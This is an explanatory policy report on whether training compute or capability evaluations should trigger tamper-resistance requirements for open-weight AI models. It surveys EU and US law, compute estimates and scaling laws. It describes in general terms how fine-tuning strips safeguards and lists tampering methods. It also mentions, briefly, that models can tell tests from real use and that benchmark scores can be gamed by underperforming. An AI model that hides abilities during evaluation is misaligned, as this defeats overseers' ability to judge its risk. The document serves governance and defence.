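# Training compute or capability evaluations as the trigger for tamper-resistance requirements on open-weight AI models

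## Why a tamper-resistance rule needs a trigger

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*.

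The most capable open-weight models, such as GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, now come mostly from Chinese companies. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. So an ability that worries the developer of a closed model today will probably be available for download within a year.

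One proposed response is a durability requirement, under which a developer may publish a model's weights only after showing that its safeguards meet a set level of resistance to attempts to remove them. Such a rule needs a trigger, meaning a criterion for which models it covers. The two main candidates are the amount of computation used in training and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

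### Safeguards and tampering

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers for signs of misuse. These do little after an open release, because anyone running a downloaded copy can switch them off. Other safeguards are in the weights. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests in general. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data, or try to remove it afterwards with further training.

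Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal states to remove a safeguard or restore a capability. It is usually done by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen data. For example, someone could download a chat model that refuses to help write malware and fine-tune it on a small set of examples in which the assistant complies. This would remove the refusal, and the model would then help write malware using programming knowledge it already had.

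People often remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident.

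Tamper resistance is harder to pin down. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives its aim as preventing the removal of safeguards by attackers who have the weights. As a legal standard, "preventing" would be too strong. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so that a defence can only make tampering onerous. The workable definition is therefore one of degree: tamper resistance, or durability, is how far a safeguard keeps working under tampering of a stated kind and cost. Without a named attack and a budget, a claim of durability gives a regulator nothing to check. (Current safeguards mostly do badly, and many give way after a few steps of fine-tuning.)

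### Why release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers. But anyone who kept a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

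The everyday controls on closed models also depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A company that serves its model through an API can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns, limit each account's request rate, and ban abusers. When users run a downloaded model on their own hardware, the developer has no accounts to ban and no logs to read. Some researchers are working on watermarks and fingerprints that would let a developer trace modified copies to their source. It is doubtful that these would survive tampering, and even if they did, they would help identify a misused model but would not stop the misuse.

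Misusers also don't have to do the tampering themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who never modify the weights to actors with the resources of a developer. One professional team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it, and ordinary users can then download the stripped copy. The largest models need a great deal of hardware to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, but hardware is less of an obstacle for smaller models.

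Staged release postpones the point at which a developer can no longer stop a release. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company could have stopped at any stage before it published the weights, but not afterward.

### Why the rule cannot cover every model

If release is irreversible and safeguards are weak, why not require proof of durability from everyone?

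A tamper-resistance rule needs a trigger partly because testing is expensive. To show that a safeguard is durable, a developer has to attack it competently or hire someone who can. Tse and colleagues list what such testing should cover: fine-tuning, steering the model's internal states, editing, pruning or compressing the weights, merging the model with others, distillation (training another model on its outputs) and planting backdoors. Auditors need full access to the weights, plus time and computing power for each attack. They can still get it wrong, and flawed test methods have already made some safeguards look more durable than they were. A large company can afford this testing, but a university group that adapts a model to an under-resourced language probably can't.

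For most models, spending money on tamper resistance would also not improve safety. A model that can't give meaningful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon remains harmless in those domains after someone removes its refusals. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. They mention legal drafting, medical note-taking, and users who need to keep sensitive data on their own machines. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models whose abilities in risky domains approach or match the frontier, and say they do so to avoid burdening the wider open ecosystem. They suggest only light measures for models well below the frontier.

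Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, also supports having a trigger. If an equally capable model is already available to everyone, durable safeguards on the next one add very little protection. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each adding a small and acceptable amount of risk, can together produce a large increase.

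The rule also needs a trigger because applying a demanding durability requirement to every model would come close to banning open weights. Few developers could meet it as long as most safeguards fail quickly under fine-tuning. The trigger would therefore determine which models the public can download at all, which is a lot to decide with one test.

### Two candidate triggers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold triggers a rule at a fixed amount of compute. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins, from the chips it plans to use and how long it plans to run them. It is also somewhat related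 to ability, since more training compute still yields better models. But it measures what went into a model, and a developer can do a lot to a model after the main training run. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from this later work.

A capability evaluation measures ability directly. Evaluators give the model tasks from a hazardous domain, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and compare its performance with a capability threshold. An evaluation of an open-weight model needs to measure what a skilled attacker could get it to do, and ordinary testing of the released version gives only a lower bound on that. Evaluators therefore tamper with the model before testing it, a procedure known as worst-case evaluation. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.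 An evaluation can still underestimate a model if the elicitation, the work of getting the model to show the most it can do, is poor. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators can miss a dangerous ability.

The capability evaluation measures what the model can do once its safeguards are gone, whereas the durability test that may follow it measures how much effort it takes to remove them. The two are easy to confuse because both involve an attack on the model.

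### Misses and false alarms

A trigger, whether it uses training compute or capability evaluations, determines which models the tamper-resistance requirement covers. It can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm by covering a harmless one. A model counts as dangerous if it would be dangerous after tampering, since an attacker will use the tampered version.

| | Dangerous after tampering | Harmless after tampering |
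|---|---|---|
| **Trigger covers the model** | Correct. The developer proves durability or withholds the weights. | False alarm. The developer pays for unnecessary proof, and users wait or go without. |
| **Trigger does not cover it** | Miss. The weights go out with removable safeguards, and the victims of misuse bear the cost. | Correct. The developer releases the model with no extra burden. |

False alarms and misses harm different people. A false alarm adds to the developer's expenses and delays its work. It also affects the users and safety researchers who wanted the model, some of whom will turn to another one. Hedlin argues that if American developers left the open-weight market, Chinese models would fill it and the risks would grow. A trigger that is too broad in one country could have a milder version of that effect. A miss mostly harms third parties who had no say in the release.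 The developer may face no consequences, because it is unclear who should answer for harm done with a modified model. A developer that chose its own trigger would therefore have a reason to choose a lenient one.

The two errors also differ in whether they can be corrected. A developer that withheld a harmless model can still publish it later, having lost only time, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public. A decision to release that seemed right at the time can also become a miss, because people may find better ways to draw abilities out of public weights. If a model turns out to be dangerous after release, Tse and colleagues offer only society-wide defences.

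Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous after tampering, *M* the loss from a miss and *F* the loss from a false alarm. Covering the model is better when *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, or *q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule should cover any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. This calculation assumes that coverage prevents the harm, which is optimistic, and nobody has good figures for *M*. Still, it explains why Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

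A cautious trigger produces many false alarms, however, because dangerous models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models released in a year were dangerous, a trigger that caught nine of the 10 and wrongly covered 5% of the rest would cover about 59 models, about 50 of them harmless. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how much the rule requires of the developers of those 50 models.

### What makes a good trigger

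Accuracy, meaning few misses and few false alarms, comes first, but a lawmaker also has to be able to use the thing. Six qualities matter for the comparison:

- accuracy, with misses weighted more heavily because they are permanent;
- how early the answer is known, since a developer that learns before training that the rule applies can still filter its data, while one that learns a week before launch can do little except delay;
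- cost, both to developers and to whoever checks their work;
- verifiability, or whether an outsider can confirm the result without taking the developer's word for it;
- resistance to gaming, because a developer just above the line has an incentive to appear just below it;
- legal certainty, so that a developer, a regulator and a court would all reach the same answer about the same model.

A compute threshold set in statute is certain and easy to apply, but it may become a poor proxy for danger. A careful evaluation tracks the danger more closely, though two competent teams may disagree about the result.

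### What the law requires now

As of early December 2026, the main legal duties in force are broader or vaguer than an explicit tamper-resistance requirement. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk but sets no level of tamper resistance, and its accompanying Code of Practice is non-binding. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose it. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. Tse and colleagues found in November that nobody had yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

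US federal policy has been looser still on this point. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration's voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open ones. In the table's terms, such an exemption has no false alarms but misses every dangerous open-weight model. The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers as an unknown.

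Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Its summary mentions no tamper-resistance standard in any of them, though a regulator with that power could presumably write one. For now, the compute thresholds in law trigger duties other than tamper resistance.

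## What compute thresholds in law count and require

The EU AI Act's compute threshold comes closest to triggering a tamper-resistance requirement. A developer that crosses it has to assess and reduce the model's risks, and a voluntary code on how to do this mentions fine-tuning attacks. American thresholds are ten times higher and mostly require disclosure.

### How a model comes under the EU's stricter rules

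Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act treats training compute as evidence of capability, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high impact capabilities.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this level rises as the field advances. This is an awkward test for a tamper-resistance requirement because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one comes out. An open-weight model several months behind the frontier could give real help with a cyberattack without being among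 the most advanced.

A developer must estimate its compute before the main training run and, if the estimate is over the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is under the threshold, the developer must keep tracking its total, since later training can push the model over. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), that developers typically know whether a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the final run begins. That leaves a little time to filter dangerous material out of the training data.

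A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model will not match the most advanced models, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe. Safeguards may count towards the developer's later duty to reduce risk, but they do not exempt it from that duty. This is the right approach for open-weight models, because an attacker can remove their safeguards.

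The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of business and individual users. This route could catch a dangerous model that used little compute. However, the developer of such a model has no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission has to find the model first. The developer's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision, which may be after the weights are public. The Commission's guidelines list no designated model, and reports of formal designations remain unconfirmed.

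Open-weight developers also lose an exemption when their model is classified as posing systemic risk. The exemption frees developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from having to write technical documentation for regulators, provide information to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It doesn't cover the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and a licence that bars commercial use or charges the largest users doesn't qualify. Losing the exemption adds paperwork, but the duties that matter for tampering come from Article 55.

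Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties apply to developers outside the EU. Uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market if the upload is part of a commercial activity, even when the download is free. The developer is responsible, not the hosting site. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

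### The clause on fine-tuning attacks

The Code of Practice mentions fine-tuning, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Measure 5.1 of the chapter on systemic risk, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The developer must also take into account how it plans to release the model. For an open-weight release, refusal training that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo seems unlikely to be sufficiently robust.

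Several other parts of the chapter support this reading:

- Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations of how well the mitigations work, and again gives fine-tuning attacks as an example.
- Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation at least as good as that of the misusers the developer is worried about.
- Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for attackers circumventing or deactivating the mitigations.
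- Measure 4.2 bars a developer from releasing a model unless it has found the systemic risks acceptable.

Together, these come close to a durability requirement, under which developers attack the safeguards, allow for their failure, and withhold the model if the remaining risk is too high. But the chapter does not specify how durable the safeguards must be. It gives no list of attacks they must survive, no number of fine-tuning steps and no budget for the attacker. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

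The drafters were more exact about the theft of unreleased weights. For that threat, the chapter's glossary describes a non-state attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A similar definition for tampering would have brought the standard much closer to being checkable.

The depth of testing also depends on how much the developer's safety case relies on safeguards. A developer that can show its model is harmless with refusals removed has little reason to prove that the refusals are durable. OpenAI partly relied on this argument for gpt-oss. This approach is sensible, and in effect it adds a second, capability-based trigger after the compute threshold, but the developer runs the capability test and decides what counts as passing.

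Some of the chapter's remedies, such as recalling a model (Measure 4.2) or monitoring its inputs and outputs (Measure 5.1), don't suit open weights. Measure 5.1 also suggests filtering the training data and not publishing the weights at first, which are more useful for open models.

Most of the important open-weight developers haven't signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI as signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.AI. Developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means. They could argue that Article 55 requires less than Measure 5.1.

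A formal European standard could settle the level, but none is in preparation. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the standards bodies for one on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

### What counts as training compute

The Act counts cumulative compute, meaning all the operations that went into making the model more capable before release. According to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

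Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts fine-tuning and other later training toward a model's total compute. It also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that it distilled into this one. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

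For a rough estimate of the main run, there is a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The 6 is approximately the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

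Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a dense model, which means that it uses all of its parameters for every token. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold. The guidelines also allow a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, running at roughly 40% of peak speed. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, this comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results agree reasonably well, and the difference of about 15% may arise because the chip hours include work outside the main run.

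Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a sparse model. It has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

So Kimi K2 is at less than a third of the threshold, although it has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. The result depends on the choice of N, because using the full trillion parameters would give about 9.3 × 10^25, far above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines do define N as the total number of parameters, but the formula is only for dense models. For any other model, the developer counts the operations actually performed, so the parameters a sparse model skips add nothing to the count.

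Z.AI released GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.3, in February 2026. The model is also sparse, with about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters active per token. Z.AI trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 380% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% |
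| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 68% |

These figures leave out most of what happens after pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on later training. A similar share would leave both sparse models below the threshold. But GLM-5 would cross it if later training and synthetic data added about 50% to its compute, and outsiders can't tell whether they did. The guidelines also accept estimates that the developer judges to be within 30% of the true figure, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used slightly more than 10^25.

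### Why strong sparse models fall below the line

Most sparse language models use a design called a mixture of experts. The developer divides large parts of the network into many smaller blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on.

The model can therefore spread its knowledge over all its parameters without using all of them at every step. Different tokens draw on different experts, and the compute for each token depends only on the experts that the router picks. A trillion-parameter model can thus take little compute to train for its size, and little to run. Developers build models this way for that reason, and would do so without any regulation.

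Sparse models of this size can stay under the threshold even after very long training. With 32 billion active parameters, a developer would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP in the main training run, more than three times what Moonshot used. The leading Chinese open-weight models of the past two years have mostly been sparse. If their successors keep similar proportions, the EU presumption will not cover some of the most capable open-weight models, even though it covers a less capable dense model from 2024.

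Apart from the compute presumption, Article 51 also allows the Commission to designate a model like Kimi K2 based on its benchmark results. The evaluation, rather than the compute threshold, would then be the trigger.

### The pressure to raise the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't need a new vote on the whole law. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Nearly all the pressure has been to raise the figure.

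The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that the stricter duties would apply to only about five to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, set up a quick way to contest the presumption, and consider triggers based on capability. That same month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.

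Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year. They think compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also note that as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of ability. However, a regulator can examine only a limited number of models, which is a reason to raise it.

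The recommended change would make the threshold a worse trigger for a durability requirement. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would cover none of the three models in the table. A higher threshold would save the AI Office from examining many harmless models, but it would also miss more harmful open-weight ones. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold need not be perfect because the Commission can still designate models below it, but for open-weight models this helps only if the Commission acts before release.

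*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, and does not list a new threshold among the items discussed, so the threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 in late 2026. The JRC has also published a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities from benchmarks, which could eventually supplement the compute threshold.

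### The Digital Omnibus and the start of enforcement

Two things changed in the summer of 2026. The first was the adoption of the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which amends the AI Act, mainly to simplify the rules and delay those for high-risk AI systems, such as AI in regulated products. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had preferred to keep the compute threshold out of the wider simplification effort.

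The Omnibus does contain a rule about weak safeguards that has no compute threshold. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards that withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards would presumably be a significant modification, and if so, the rule does not quite require tamper resistance. It shows that lawmakers can regulate safeguards without a compute trigger when they can name the harm precisely enough.

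The second change came on 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to enforce the stricter duties, which had applied since August 2025. It can now inspect a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a recall.

The Commission may have too few staff to use these powers well. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

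Regulators largely have to trust even the compute figures that developers report. Uuk reports that in November 2026 a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to check the compute and evaluation results that developers declare. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate of compute, since a large gap between them would point to an error or a false report. Undeclared training runs are harder to find, and the options include protecting whistleblowers and asking cloud companies to identify their largest customers.

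### Compute thresholds in American law

American lawmakers have mostly settled on 10^26 operations.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Report training, safety tests and weight security to the government |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Keep a safety plan; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
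| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports and report serious incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, effective January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reporting |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 | 10^26 operations | Take part in federal testing before deployment |

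President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first government measure to use a compute threshold. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Like the EU rules, its definition of a dangerous general-purpose model applied regardless of any safeguards the developer had added against misuse. The order only required companies to report, and President Trump revoked it when he took office.

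SB 1047 came closer to a durability requirement than any American law now in force. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a covered model and its derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned, from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties for it. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model would have remained a derivative of the original.

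Fine-tuning that strips out refusals takes a tiny fraction of 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 1047 would therefore have treated nearly every tampered copy as a derivative, and the original developer would have had to consider before release what people could do with it. The EU guidelines set a comparable threshold: someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it only after using more than a third of the original compute. SB 1047 was more explicit about what the original developer would have had to do when a modification fell below the threshold, although its "reasonable care" standard would have left the courts to decide how durable a safeguard had to be.

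Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection was that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, keeps the compute threshold and drops the duty to prevent harm from derivatives. The threshold counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as well as the original training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do about it. The law doesn't require safeguards to survive tampering. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates.

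The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul agreed to sign the act in exchange for amendments that removed this prohibition and brought it close to SB 53. The amended act is stricter mainly on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

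None of the three open-weight models in the earlier table would reach 10^26 operations. The revenue test in the state laws leaves another gap for open weights, because a small company can publish a model as dangerous as a large company's.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would use the same threshold to bring developers into a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The bill and the more recent SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals will lapse unless Congress passes them by early January 2027, when its current term ends.

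## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

Among language models of about the same age, training compute predicts general ability fairly well, but it is less reliable for predicting any single dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems. Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept this, and defend the thresholds as an easy way to choose which models to examine more closely.

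### Why more compute makes a more capable model

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and training data, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. In 2022 a DeepMind study, known for its model Chinchilla, fitted this one:

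L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of training gets the loss below 1.69. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If a developer divides its compute between them in the best way, the formula gives these values:

| Training compute | Predicted loss |
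|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.91 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.85 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.80 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about 30% of the loss that training can still remove. Later researchers corrected the constants in this relationship, and today's models follow somewhat different curves, but loss still falls smoothly as compute increases.

Lower loss usually comes with better performance on many tasks, because a model that predicts the next line of a program well has had to learn some programming. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) mentions exceptions in which larger models did worse, though on some of these tasks still larger models recovered. An ability can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls gradually. Sometimes the scoring causes this, since a maths test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit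 for getting closer. A developer can therefore forecast a model's loss quite precisely without knowing whether the model will be able to find flaws in a bank's software.

Loss also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, though it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of the skills that would help an attacker probably come from reinforcement learning.

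### Where the link to danger weakens

Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". If all three correlations were 0.9 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at about 0.73.

For a durability requirement, the most important weakness of compute as a predictor is that general ability is an imperfect guide to skill in a particular hazardous domain. Two models with the same general ability can have different strengths, depending largely on their training data. A model trained on more code will probably be better at hacking, and filtering out virology papers will produce a model with less knowledge of virology for the same compute. The FLOP count depends on the number of training tokens, not their content. A compute threshold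 therefore gives developers no credit for filtering, although filtering is one of the few protections that an attacker can't simply disable.

Training compute predicts dangerous capability even less well for specialised models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biology, where scaling has been studied less and data quality matters more.

### The case for compute as a first filter

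Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, still think training compute is the best available way to pick out models for scrutiny, partly because developers can count it easily and estimate it before training begins.

Outsiders can check training compute, at least in principle. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking a capability score requires access to the model and the expertise to test it, and regulators often have neither.

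Compute is also hard to game. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a worse model, and usually a less dangerous one. A developer can more easily train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark while keeping the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. A high threshold therefore applies mainly to developers that can afford to comply.

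They think a crude measure like compute should trigger only light duties, such as notifying a regulator and evaluating the model, and that the evaluation results should determine any heavier requirements, including which safeguards the model needs. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they carry out a full risk assessment.

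On this principle, a compute threshold alone shouldn't trigger a durability requirement, which is expensive to meet and can block a release. Heim and Koessler allow an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few rich companies, but that doesn't help much with open-weight models, because Kimi K2 and GLM-5 were both trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed models in that range below the frontier and described a threshold there as very cautious.

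Compute could more reasonably trigger a duty to withhold the weights until someone has done a worst-case evaluation. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures of this kind if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. A delay of a few weeks is a small burden given that nobody can reverse a release.

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute has aged less well, because developers have since used more compute for later training. They gave this advice partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, in the largest case they knew of among big models, about 14%. They did recognise that work after pre-training could improve a model as much as five to 20 times more compute would, and they suggested that regulators could set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. This margin would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP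 to 10^24. It matters more for open-weight models, because anyone can apply future methods to weights published today.

### Who would pay for testing every model

Evaluating every model, with no compute threshold, would be hardest on small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that this would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no danger. Many startups could not afford them, though large companies could. The article proposes that regulators require tests only above a compute threshold, and restrict a model only if the tests find something dangerous.

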